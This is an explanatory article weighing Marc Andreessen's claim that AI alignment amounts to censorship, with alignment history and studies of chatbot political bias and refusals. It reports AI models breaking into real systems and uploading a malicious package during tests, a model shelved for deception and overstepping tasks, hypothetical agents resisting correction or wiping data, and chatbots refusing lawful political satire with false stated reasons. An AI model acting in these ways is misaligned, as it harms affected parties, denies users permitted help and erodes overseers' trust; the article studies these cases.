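# AI as the control layer for everything: Marc Andreessen's argument about AI censorship

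## What Andreessen claimed, and the steps of the argument

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and venture capitalist who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will become the "control layer" of modern life. He means that people will deal with schools, hospitals, banks and governments largely through AI systems, and that whoever decides what those systems may say will hold far more power than social-media moderators did. He developed the argument in tweets, an essay and several long interviews between December 2022 and December 2024. He mainly criticizes "AI alignment", the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its makers intend, and he describes it as a new form of speech control.

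Marc Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, co-founded the browser company Netscape and later joined Facebook's board, according to the introduction to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz launched Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm usually called a16z. It managed more than $40 billion around the start of 2025, according to the Hoover Institution. The firm invests in AI companies, so Andreessen has money at stake in how governments treat them.

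### How a company sets what a chatbot says

A company starts with an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next word well. Andreessen explained this stage decently in lay terms on The Jordan Harbinger Show, where he called the result "a very fancy autocomplete" that continues whatever the user has typed. The choice of text matters because the model picks up the opinions and habits of speech that are common in it.

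Preference training comes next. People, or other AI models working from written guidelines, compare answers and mark the better one, and the company trains the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. The model acquires much of its tone at this stage, along with many of its refusals to answer or carry out requests. When someone opens a conversation, the product also gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. A company can also add filters, separate programs that scan the question or the answer and block what they flag.

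People have to write the rating guidelines, the system prompt and the filter rules, but a model can absorb a slant from its training text without anyone writing it down. A lopsided answer could come from those written rules or from the training text, which matters for Andreessen's later claim that what people experience from these systems is overwhelmingly intentional.

### The statements, 2022 to 2024

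On 3 December 2022, three days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Andreessen tweeted that "AI regulation", "AI ethics", "AI safety" and "AI censorship" were "the same thing." Two minutes later he added that "AI is a tool for use by people" and "Censoring AI = censoring people." On this reasoning, if a chatbot is something like a pen, a limit on the chatbot is a limit on the person writing with it. Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen's bad AI take* preserves the first tweet, along with a report by The Intercept that quotes the second.

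Andreessen's tweets had treated AI as a tool for the user, but six months later he described it as a layer between the user and everything else. He did so in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay a16z published on 6 June 2023. The essay discusses five fears about AI. Andreessen rejects four of them, that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or deepen inequality, and accepts the fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things. The control-layer claim is part of his answer on ruining society, where the feared harm is hate speech and misinformation. He writes that "AI is highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world", and that the fight over what it may say will therefore be more important, "by a lot", than the fight over social media.

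In the tweet, Andreessen had equated AI safety with censorship, but in the essay he aims that charge at AI alignment instead. He uses "AI safety" for the worry that AI will literally kill people, which he dismisses separately as a "category error", and "AI alignment" for the worry about social harm. Researchers generally use "alignment" more broadly, for the whole problem of getting a system to do what its makers intend, including the risk of losing control of it. Andreessen objects to alignment by asking what AI should be aligned with and, if the answer is human values, "Whose human values?" Speaking to Harbinger after the essay came out, he went further and said that people who wanted social-media-style speech controls had "hijacked" the original safety movement.

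He kept up the theme through 2023. On Joe Rogan's podcast on 19 July, he described how officials in Washington talk about AI. He said conversations with the "exact same person" go very differently once China comes up (Mollman, 2023). In October he published a manifesto that counted trust and safety measures, the rules and teams that online platforms use to remove or limit content, as an "enemy" (Fortune, 2023).

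Andreessen returned to Rogan's show on 26 November 2024, but his exact words there are less certain than those of his other statements. They circulate mainly through two versions by the newsletter writer Ben Averbook. In *Silicon Valley's Warning*, Averbook has Andreessen saying that AI control "has the potential to be" a thousand times worse than social media censorship, because AI will be "the control layer on everything". In his caption to a clip on X, which Hot Air (2024) reposted the next day, Averbook gives the claim as AI control "will be 1000x worse" and adds a list: "Your kids' education, your loans, your front door." The first version describes a possibility and the second makes a prediction, so at least one must be a paraphrase. The gist matches what Andreessen said elsewhere, but neither wording can safely be quoted as his.

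The interview with Bari Weiss of The Free Press, released on 10 December 2024, is better documented, since several outlets printed the passage and agree on its key sentence: "AI is going to be the control layer for everything in the future." UnHerd (2024) quotes Andreessen calling political control of AI "a thousand times more dangerous" than political control of social media, then "maybe a million times", though he offered no calculation for either number. Hot Air (2024) prints his explanation of what "control layer" means in practice, which is that people who deal with the health care system, the education system or the government will be dealing with AI.

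### What changed between the essay and the interviews

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen presented social media companies mainly as targets of outside pressure. He blamed government agencies, activist groups and other organisations for pressing them to suppress more and more content. He placed the supporters of alignment among "the American coastal elites", a group in which he included many people who work in technology.

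By December 2024 he was accusing the AI companies themselves, telling Weiss that they were "born woke" and born as censorship machines. He said social media companies had taken about a decade to become that way, and that the AI companies had studied their experience and decided to build in censorship from the start. He called the result "100% intentional", citing Google's Gemini, which had drawn a black George Washington, and said "large sets of people in these companies" write policies down and encode them. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative advocacy site, reports that he also said in the interview that many of these people came from social media moderation, and that there are sometimes as many censors as engineers. Andreessen also said he had complained about chatbots' "patronizing moral lectures" to a professor who worked at one of the AI companies, and the professor replied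 that undergraduates like them and expect technology to behave that way.

In the essay, Andreessen warned that a few people would decide what AI may say. He went further in the Weiss interview, where he borrowed Elon Musk's argument that a politically controlled AI has to learn to lie, and said the ultimate dystopia would be a world run by an AI "programmed to lie". Giving a false answer is a good deal worse than withholding one when people consult the system about their health or their taxes.

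Andreessen also changed how he portrayed China. In 2023 he described it as a rival that America had to beat, a state that treats AI as a means of controlling its population. In 2024 he said America might build a "China-style social credit system" of its own.

Andreessen changed his politics between the two dates. He had backed Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, but in the summer of 2024 he endorsed Donald Trump, and The Free Press found that he had donated at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump groups. He cited his meetings with Biden officials as one reason, and says they told him the government meant to control AI through a few large companies. Those meetings may explain much of the harder tone, but he had already made the central claim about the control layer in the essay, a year before the endorsement.

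He has since used the image of a layer more positively. The summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), his May 2026 return to Rogan's show, describes AI as "a universal layer of cognitive augmentation".

### The argument in five steps

Andreessen never set the argument out formally. Put together from the essay and the interviews, it runs like this.

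1. **AI will mediate most dealings with institutions.** People will learn, borrow, seek treatment and apply for permits by talking to an AI system. This is a forecast, and Andreessen treats it as one. He told Weiss that AI is "not in charge yet".

2. **Someone sets what the AI may say.** AI is "owned by people and controlled by people", as he puts it in the essay, so its limits are human decisions. Guidelines, system prompts and filters are the places where people make them.

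3. **Limits, once they exist, widen under pressure.** Andreessen's evidence is social media, where he says he had a front-row seat. A platform adopts a rule against something nearly everyone deplores, such as a particular slur or a plainly false report that the Pope has died. Agencies and pressure groups then see that a mechanism for removal exists and ask for it to cover whatever they dislike. He is categorical about this: "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability."

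4. **A narrow group now sets the limits.** In the essay this is "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers", whose outlook most people in the world do not share. In the interviews it is the staff of the AI companies.

5. **So the fight over AI matters more than the fight over social media.** The same kind of people will apply the same kind of rules, and this time to the system through which everyone deals with everything.

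The first two steps are enough to show that the stakes are high, and they would worry even someone who had no objection to the politics of the people in step 4. Steps 3 and 4 give the reason to expect abuse. Step 3 is an argument from analogy, and it depends on AI companies responding to pressure roughly as social media companies did. After 2024 Andreessen relies on it less, because a company that intended to censor from the start would not have to be pushed into it gradually.

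### A loan application

Andreessen mentions loans only in passing, if Averbook's caption is right, but they illustrate well why he thinks AI differs in kind from a social network. In the same conversation with Rogan, he complained at length about a related issue, "debanking", the closing of customers' bank accounts under what he described as government pressure.

Suppose a woman who owns a small gun shop wants to borrow $50,000 to expand it, and she also writes angry posts about a local firearms ordinance. A social network removes one of the posts. She loses some readers and may be right to resent it, but she can see that the post is gone, and she can publish the same words elsewhere. Her loan officer has no reason to know or care about the removal. The bank looks at her income, debts and repayment record.

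Suppose a bank uses an AI system to handle loan applications. A firearms dealer asks which loans would suit her business, and the system declines to discuss firearms because the company that built the model wrote a broad safety rule and the bank left it in place. She never learns that the bank offers a suitable loan. If she applies anyway, the system summarises her file, and it may describe her trade as a risk if the people who rated the model's answers during training marked down favourable talk about guns. The system then scores her application and drafts the rejection letter. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, but here the same system writes those reasons. She could try another bank, but it may use the same model.

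Nobody in the story meant to punish her for her opinions, but a rule about what a chatbot may discuss came to affect who gets credit, without anyone rewriting it. Andreessen means this extra power when he says "control layer", and its extent depends on how much of the decision the bank hands over to the AI. If a human officer still reads the original papers and decides, the AI influences the decision only through what its summary emphasises or leaves out.

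### What he concedes, and what he proposes

Andreessen accepts that AI will have some limits. "There is no absolutist free speech position", he writes in the essay. Every country outlaws some content, and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence, so any technology that carries or generates speech will have some restrictions.

The concession fits poorly with step 3. If every system must have some limits, and limits always grow, then no wording of the rules will keep them narrow. Andreessen does not spell this out, but it may explain why he focuses on increasing the number of people who can set the rules and says little about how to write better ones. His essay ends with a plan to let large companies and startups build AI as fast as they can, deny the large ones any protection from competitors, and let open-source AI spread without regulatory barriers.

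Open source is a direct response to step 4. Most AI models described as open source are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. A bank, a school or a private person with such a model can change the original developer's limits by writing a new system prompt, removing the filters or retraining the model on other preferences.

Competition among the companies is supposed to serve a similar purpose, but Andreessen worries that regulation will weaken it. He borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers grew rich from the ban. He argues that people with sincere fears about AI will win new rules, and that the largest companies will shape those rules to keep rivals out, much as he thinks the big American banks did with the financial reforms of 2010. Fewer people would then set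 the limits, because there would be fewer companies. His firm, which makes its money by investing in startups, also campaigns for them under the name "Little Tech". *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) discusses this cause alongside disputes about censorship inside the AI safety community.

In the July 2023 conversation with Rogan, quoted in The Blaze's *Watch Joe Rogan's face as tech legend shares dark plans* (2023), Andreessen said that people in Washington were looking for ways to regulate or ban open source. He thinks a ban would be ugly to enforce because it would mean watching what runs on every private computer, perhaps through an "agent" built into each chip, and then deciding whether to send someone to the home of a person running unapproved software.

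The one fear Andreessen accepts is that people will use AI to do harm. He would punish the person who does the harm rather than restrict the model. Hacking, theft and bioweapons are already illegal, he says, and police and security services should have AI of their own for defence.

In late 2024, he told Weiss that he wanted the culture to change and hoped the incoming Trump administration would help expose the companies' practices, so that the public would refuse to put up with them. By contrast, in his essay eighteen months earlier, he had mainly wanted to keep government away from AI output.

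## Is aligning an AI the same as censoring it?

Andreessen's accusation of censorship holds only if alignment is mainly about what an AI may say. Researchers and companies use the word "alignment" for at least three kinds of work, and a person can reasonably favour one and oppose another.

The oldest meaning of alignment is getting a model to pursue the goal its operators give it, by means they would accept. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to reduce the number of errors in a customer database. The agent brings the number to zero by deleting every record that contains an error, which is half the customer records. Training the agent not to do this doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

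Companies also train models to refuse to help with dangerous tasks, such as making a nerve agent. This limits what users can get from the model, though few people would call it political.

AI developers also shape the moral and political tone of the answers, including whether the model lectures users, which jokes it will write, and how it describes abortion or immigration. Andreessen complains almost entirely about tone, and the word "censorship" is most plausible here.

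### Where the word came from

Andreessen sees the change in vocabulary as evidence that alignment is a form of censorship. In his essay, he says the name for AI risk recently changed from "AI safety" to "AI alignment" as worries about social harm partly displaced the fear of extinction. On The Jordan Harbinger Show in 2023, he said the name had changed "about eight, 10 years ago" and attributed the change to the 2016 election. He said that people who could not believe anyone had voted for the winner on purpose blamed Russia and social media, and that the same shift happened in AI.

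His dates are about right, but they contradict his explanation, because eight to ten years before 2023 is 2013 to 2015, before the election.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, was using the word "aligning" by the end of 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein about machines smarter than the best human minds. In a passage reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, they warn that such a machine could have reason to deceive its operators and "resist interventions designed to change or debug its behavior". They want to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct it,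 since the first version is bound to contain mistakes. The passage does not discuss offensive language or elections.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was writing about the "value alignment problem" in November 2014, according to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky took up the term in 2015. It is unclear who coined it. In another LessWrong discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one participant asked Russell, who said he hadn't, while another remembered Russell suggesting it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Russell and Yudkowsky were both trying to keep powerful AI under human control, so the dispute doesn't help Andreessen's argument.

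The word "alignment" became much more common after 2016. The LessWrong post dates its takeoff to 2018, when a research newsletter and a new site, the Alignment Forum, adopted it. People used both to discuss the control problem. The safety movement chose the name for itself, which is evidence against the idea that outsiders brought it in along with rules about speech.

Andreessen's argument is stronger when applied to what later happened to the word "alignment". Paul Christiano, a pioneer of preference training, warned about this in a post that Longterm Wiki dates to 13 December 2022, ten days after Andreessen's tweet equating AI safety with censorship. Christiano feared that companies would use alignment methods to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people annoyed by those systems would turn against alignment. Casper quotes the warning and agrees with it in *Existential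 AI safety is not separate from near-term*. Six months after Christiano's post, Andreessen published an essay that closely fits the prediction.

### One set of tools for three jobs

In his reply, Casper also disputed the general notion that work on preventing catastrophe is separate from work on present-day systems. If he is right, giving the respectable part of alignment its own name can't fully protect it from Andreessen's criticism.

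Preference training works the same way whatever the raters' guidelines contain. Given different instructions, the same staff and computers could produce a model that won't explain nerve agents, one that won't discuss firearms, or one that praises the governing party in every conversation about tax. A company that becomes good at alignment therefore also becomes good at censorship, if it wants to censor or a government orders it to. Better methods make this worse because they also make a model follow its developer's bad wishes more exactly.

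This point is the strongest in Andreessen's case, and it doesn't depend on a conspiracy. But it shows only what a company could do. Finding out what companies have done requires measuring slant and refusals in their models. A company can also use preference training to make a model lecture less. And some ways of controlling an AI agent have nothing to do with speech, such as denying it network access or requiring a person to approve each payment.

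Andreessen would still ask whose values the raters are teaching. Russell's partial answer is that the machine should have no values of its own to promote. His example on Edge is a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. A robot with an English owner learns the same about tea. Each robot learns what its own household wants without coming to want the drink itself, and no committee has to choose between coffee and tea. Russell has had to defend this idea against misreading before. Gardels recounts in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell objected to an earlier Gardels essay for attacking a "strawman" version of alignment.

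The answer works well in the hot drinks example, but less well when one person's wishes affect somebody else, because the robot then needs a rule for weighing their wishes against each other, and a person has to choose that rule. It also doesn't help much in the nerve agent example, where the aim is to overrule the user. So "Whose human values?" is a fair question about refusals and tone, but a much weaker objection to an instruction not to delete the customer database.

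The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected in 2023 that Andreessen had conflated safety concerns with trust and safety. The 2022 tweet is plainly open to this objection, but the essay is less so because it discusses extinction and harmful speech as separate risks. Andreessen also described to Harbinger a "schism" in which people who feared being killed by AI were frustrated with people who worried about bad words.

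Andreessen treats the fear of AI acting against people as superstition, and the rest of alignment as speech control. This leaves out failures such as an agent wiping a database, which involves neither a plot to kill people nor an attempt to censor the AI.

### The toaster and the control layer

That omission matters more because Andreessen expects AI to do so much. He writes that AI has no goals and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will", but in the same essay he expects it to become the control layer for everything in the world. In that role, AI would make decisions that a toaster doesn't, such as whether to approve a mortgage.

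Andreessen's claims that AI will run everything and that it doesn't want anything don't strictly contradict each other. Accounting software runs much of the economy without wanting anything. Andreessen can say that AI will run schools and banks in the same sense, with people deciding what it does, so the only real question is which people decide. His argument then depends on whether the people in charge of an AI system can make it do what they intend.

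He defended that premise at length in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, recorded in June 2023 with the technology writer Ben Thompson. He argued that animals fight for dominance because they descend from the winners of billions of years of violent competition, whereas people build AI as a tool, so "it has what we design into it" and lacks the drive to conquer. When Harbinger raised the writer Sam Harris's example of a chess program that would beat Garry Kasparov ten times out of ten, Andreessen gave a similar answer: "machines are just machines. We decide what to do with them."

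He also attacked the best-known story of an AI going wrong without malice, in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips turns everyone and everything in the world into paperclips. Andreessen thinks the story requires a machine clever enough to escape all human control but stupid enough to care only about paperclips. Its defenders reply with orthogonality, the idea that a system can have any level of intelligence and almost any goal. Andreessen considers this a sleight of hand. He said chatbots can already discuss moral questions well, so a far more intelligent machine would not be morally blind.

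Neither argument fully answers the concern it addresses. Soares and Fallenstein worried that a machine's goals could put it at odds with people and give it a reason to resist correction, which could happen even if it didn't inherit an animal's temper. Patel similarly pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl power plant did not want it to melt down. A model that can explain why fraud is wrong has shown that it knows the moral arguments, but it may not act on them, just as many fraudsters don't. Thompson also noted that Andreessen himself separated intelligence from motive, since he expected a machine cleverer than people to have no will of its own. Andreessen replied by comparing his opponents' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, which doesn't really address the point.

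"Design" also overstates how much control companies have over what they make. Engineers write code that adjusts the model's parameters instead of setting them by hand, and the company has to test the finished model to find out how it behaves.

Thompson asked Andreessen what would change his mind. Andreessen said it would be the system waking up one day and doing "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do". His half-joking examples were an AI that builds its own chip plants and one that hires a hitman to kill him and leaves a money trail.

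Nothing like that has happened, but in 2026 developers twice reported models acting against the developers' intentions in ways that bear on his premise. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

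Andreessen could fairly point out that people made the important mistakes here. They set the models to work on break-ins, told them something false about where they were, and left the connection open. The models were pursuing an assigned task, and none of them tried to take over anything. But his question about which people are in control has an awkward answer, because no one at Anthropic or in a rival faction decided to attack a real company. The models carried on after taking in evidence that should have stopped them.

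By Andreessen's own test these incidents don't count, because the models weren't devious. That seems to me the wrong test for a control layer.

 A hospital whose system has altered the dosing records will not care much whether the system meant to.

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

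This partly supports Andreessen. He told Thompson that engineers build something, test it, find the risks and then work out how to contain them. OpenAI did much the same when it tested its model, disliked the results and held it back. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the process Andreessen recommends is alignment work in the oldest sense of the word, and the reported failures had nothing to do with offensive opinions. The failures also count against the idea that a machine has only what its makers design into it, since OpenAI had not set out to build a model that oversteps its authority.

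Would-be censors also have difficulty making an AI follow orders reliably. A government that wants an AI to lie to its citizens needs that reliability as much as a citizen who wants honest help with her taxes. As long as developers have imperfect control over AI, Andreessen's "small and isolated coterie" has less power than he fears. If developers solve this problem, the coterie will have more power, and his question about who gives the orders will become more pressing.

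### Do limits only ever grow?

When Andreessen published his claim that restrictions on speech inevitably widen, there was already a counterexample. Elon Musk had bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, with Andreessen's firm among the investors. Within weeks Musk restored many suspended accounts and the company stopped enforcing its rule against misleading claims about COVID-19. The essay seems to allow for such cases, since it describes the pressure on social media as growing "with only certain exceptions", but if there are exceptions, the widening is a tendency rather than inevitable.

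Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provided a larger exception on 7 January 2025. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and lift some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. Meta would aim its automated filters mainly at illegal material and severe violations, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud.

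Someone who shares Andreessen's view can reply that it took a change of owner to loosen Twitter's rules and a presidential election to loosen Meta's. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called the election a "cultural tipping point". On this view, limits tighten gradually and loosen only when something major happens.

The ratchet is a more believable claim than the inevitable slope, but a weaker one. Two of the most important platforms loosened their rules within about two and a half years, so the shocks can't be very rare. Meta did this without a new owner, since Zuckerberg controlled the company before and after. It moved back up the slope but kept its rules against child exploitation and terrorism, stopping near the limits that Andreessen's essay accepts as nearly universal.

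Both episodes support his complaint about control by a few people. Musk and Zuckerberg each changed what a huge number of people could post, and users had no more say in loosening the rules than in tightening them. An AI company could tighten or loosen its rating guidelines just as abruptly.

WIRED replied to the essay in 2023 that AI being difficult to police doesn't mean it should go unpoliced. Andreessen broadly told Thompson that people should deal with problems as they emerge. He said that if earlier generations had demanded proof of safety in advance, they would have gone without fire and the wheel. That is a reason not to restrict AI before anyone has found a problem, but it isn't a reason to leave a known problem alone. Only the slippery slope argument, that every limit leads to a hundred others, could justify that. If limits can also be loosened, a company can refuse to explain nerve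 agents without committing itself to policing its users' politics.

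## What tests and incidents show about bias and control in AI systems

Researchers can test whether companies' models do in fact treat users' politics unevenly, and since 2025 many have.

### Do chatbots lean left?

The broadest evidence that most AI models show a slant on American political questions comes from a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 questions, on matters such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Raters saw OpenAI's models as the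 most slanted, followed by those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which advertises its lack of bias.

This method measures perceptions, and Hall concedes that a true answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it. But many of the questions depend on values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and facts alone can't settle those. When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, raters found the new answers less biased and better, so at least part of the slant is easy to remove.

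Two companies published their own bias tests in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. Because that estimate covers all responses, including recipes and code, we can learn little from it about how ChatGPT answers questions on topics such as abortion.

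Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts and others without, so gaps of a few points mean little.

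In *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and that AI graders' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Hall is a paid adviser to a16z crypto, part of Andreessen's firm, on what he describes as unrelated matters. When he and his co-authors repeated their survey on models released by late summer 2025, raters judged Grok the most left-leaning.

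Grok thus did very well on Anthropic's test and worst on Hall's. Both results can be right, because Anthropic measured whether a model will write arguments for either side on request, while Hall's raters judged its answers when the user hasn't picked a side. A model can write a good essay for gun rights and still give an answer that favours gun control when someone asks its view. "Censorship" describes a failure on Anthropic's test much better than one on Hall's, because a user who can get the essay can still make her argument. The model's answers may still influence her if she never asks for the essay.

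The Washington Post reused the Westwood questions in June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how a reporter sorted the answers by hand according to whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The Post allowed only 30 words per answer, and Anthropic complained that people don't normally use its products that way. The complaint is reasonable, although Gemini usually gave both sides within the same limit. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results.

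AI models can also show political bias through tone. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests about subjects on opposite sides of politics. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a religion, offering instead to criticise particular laws and movements. A second AI scored how evenly each model's rhetoric treated the two sides, and no commercial model in their main comparison reached 50%. The team then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 1,000 prompts, rewarding balanced and useful answers. Its score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%.

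Most of that team works at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit known mainly for warning about catastrophic AI. These safety researchers were using reward-based training to make a model less partisan, whereas Andreessen's 2022 tweet equated AI safety with censorship.

The political slant of a chatbot's answers also depends on what users say about themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six leading models. On 70–77% of 500 highly partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to 14–43%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it less, to 85–93%, perhaps because it was already high.

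That sort of flattery is a fault, but a model designed to impose one party's views probably wouldn't drop them so readily. This is less reassuring for the gun-shop owner applying for a loan, because the system takes its instructions from the bank and is more likely to suit the bank than her.

Older tests that give models a political quiz deserve more caution. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass to eight open-weight models, sampling 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format. Most models' average scores were on the libertarian left, but scores varied considerably with the answer format. Random answers average out at the exact centre, so a weak model can appear moderate.

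### What models refuse to write

A refusal can leave a user without even a slanted answer to argue with. The main study of political refusals is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions. Its money comes from a trust that Meta funds but doesn't control.

In March 2026 the Board tested ten commercial models from six companies, including Meta. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of their rulers (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place it named four targets, such as the head of government or the ruling party, and made seven requests about each target, sending each request five times. It wrote in English from an Australian internet address and got 13,524 responses.

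Two of the seven requests asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these when the target was in a permissive country and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. That comparison uses at most 4,000 of the responses. There was no such gap on the other requests. Models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries and refused nearly all requests involving violence.

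Some of the reasons given for refusing were false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping on the grounds that it couldn't criticise him "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. The average also combines very different results from different companies. Grok 4 Fast, for example, wrote every flyer and limerick the Board requested.

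This comes closer to Andreessen's fear than anything in the studies of slant. A protester in Brisbane, to use the Board's example, may lawfully denounce the Saudi government, but several American models are less likely to help her do it. Any product built on those models could have the same problem. But this benefits Xi and the Saudi crown prince, who aren't among the American coastal elites Andreessen blames.

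The Board says it can't determine the cause, but its other results suggest that the models were avoiding risk more than favoring restrictive governments. When models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. When they advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of the explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive countries. A model that has learned to avoid danger might treat a flyer about Thailand's king as dangerous wherever the user lives.

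### Is the slant "100% intentional"?

Andreessen's favourite example is Google's Gemini. In February 2024, people who asked it for pictures of historical figures got a black George Washington and black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms. On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff the results were unacceptable. Google began restoring pictures of people that August, with a newer image model.

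Google plainly meant Gemini to draw varied groups of people, but it can't have wanted images of multiracial Nazis, which offended almost everyone. Andreessen is right that employees chose a policy and built it into the product, but when he says "100% intentional," he treats the policy and the absurd result as one decision. Perhaps a team with more varied politics would have caught the problem before launch.

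Political slant can also come from training data rather than a policy. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents used to train three open models. In the text the models first learned from, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances in the models' answers (r = 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). Most of the models already showed this correlation before any preference training.

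A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the text caused the answers. The researchers also found steeper imbalances, of 4.5 to one and 6.3 to one, in the smaller datasets that one developer used for later training, and people have more control over what goes into those datasets.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, blame that later stage. They asked seven small open-weight models, before and after it, which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in invented disputes, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft. Six of the seven started close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from neutral to favouring China at odds of about 18 to one, while the three Western models moved against China. Six of the seven shifted towards their maker's side, though with so few models that could be chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China.

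The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because one team studied bias between left and right while the other studied bias between rival countries. Bladon and Bent also found when the bias appeared, but that doesn't tell us whether anyone at Alibaba wanted it.

*State media control influences large language models* (2026), a set of six studies published in Nature, provides firmer evidence of bias that a model's maker didn't choose. The researchers found that AI training datasets contained material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. Commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, and Fortune (2026) names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among them. UC San Diego, where one of the researchers works, reports similar patterns across 37 countries. On this evidence, a government can influence an American chatbot by publishing large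 amounts of state media online.

The most awkward cases for Andreessen are the chatbots that lean left even though their owners wanted the opposite. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its model Arya as built on conservative principles, but in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Musk has promised an "anti-woke" Grok for years.

Companies are still responsible for slant they leave in their models, even if it began by accident. A simple instruction has been shown to reduce slant, and a model can present both sides almost every time, as Gemini has done, so a company that now releases a one-sided model has chosen to do so.

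### Musk's Grok and China's rules

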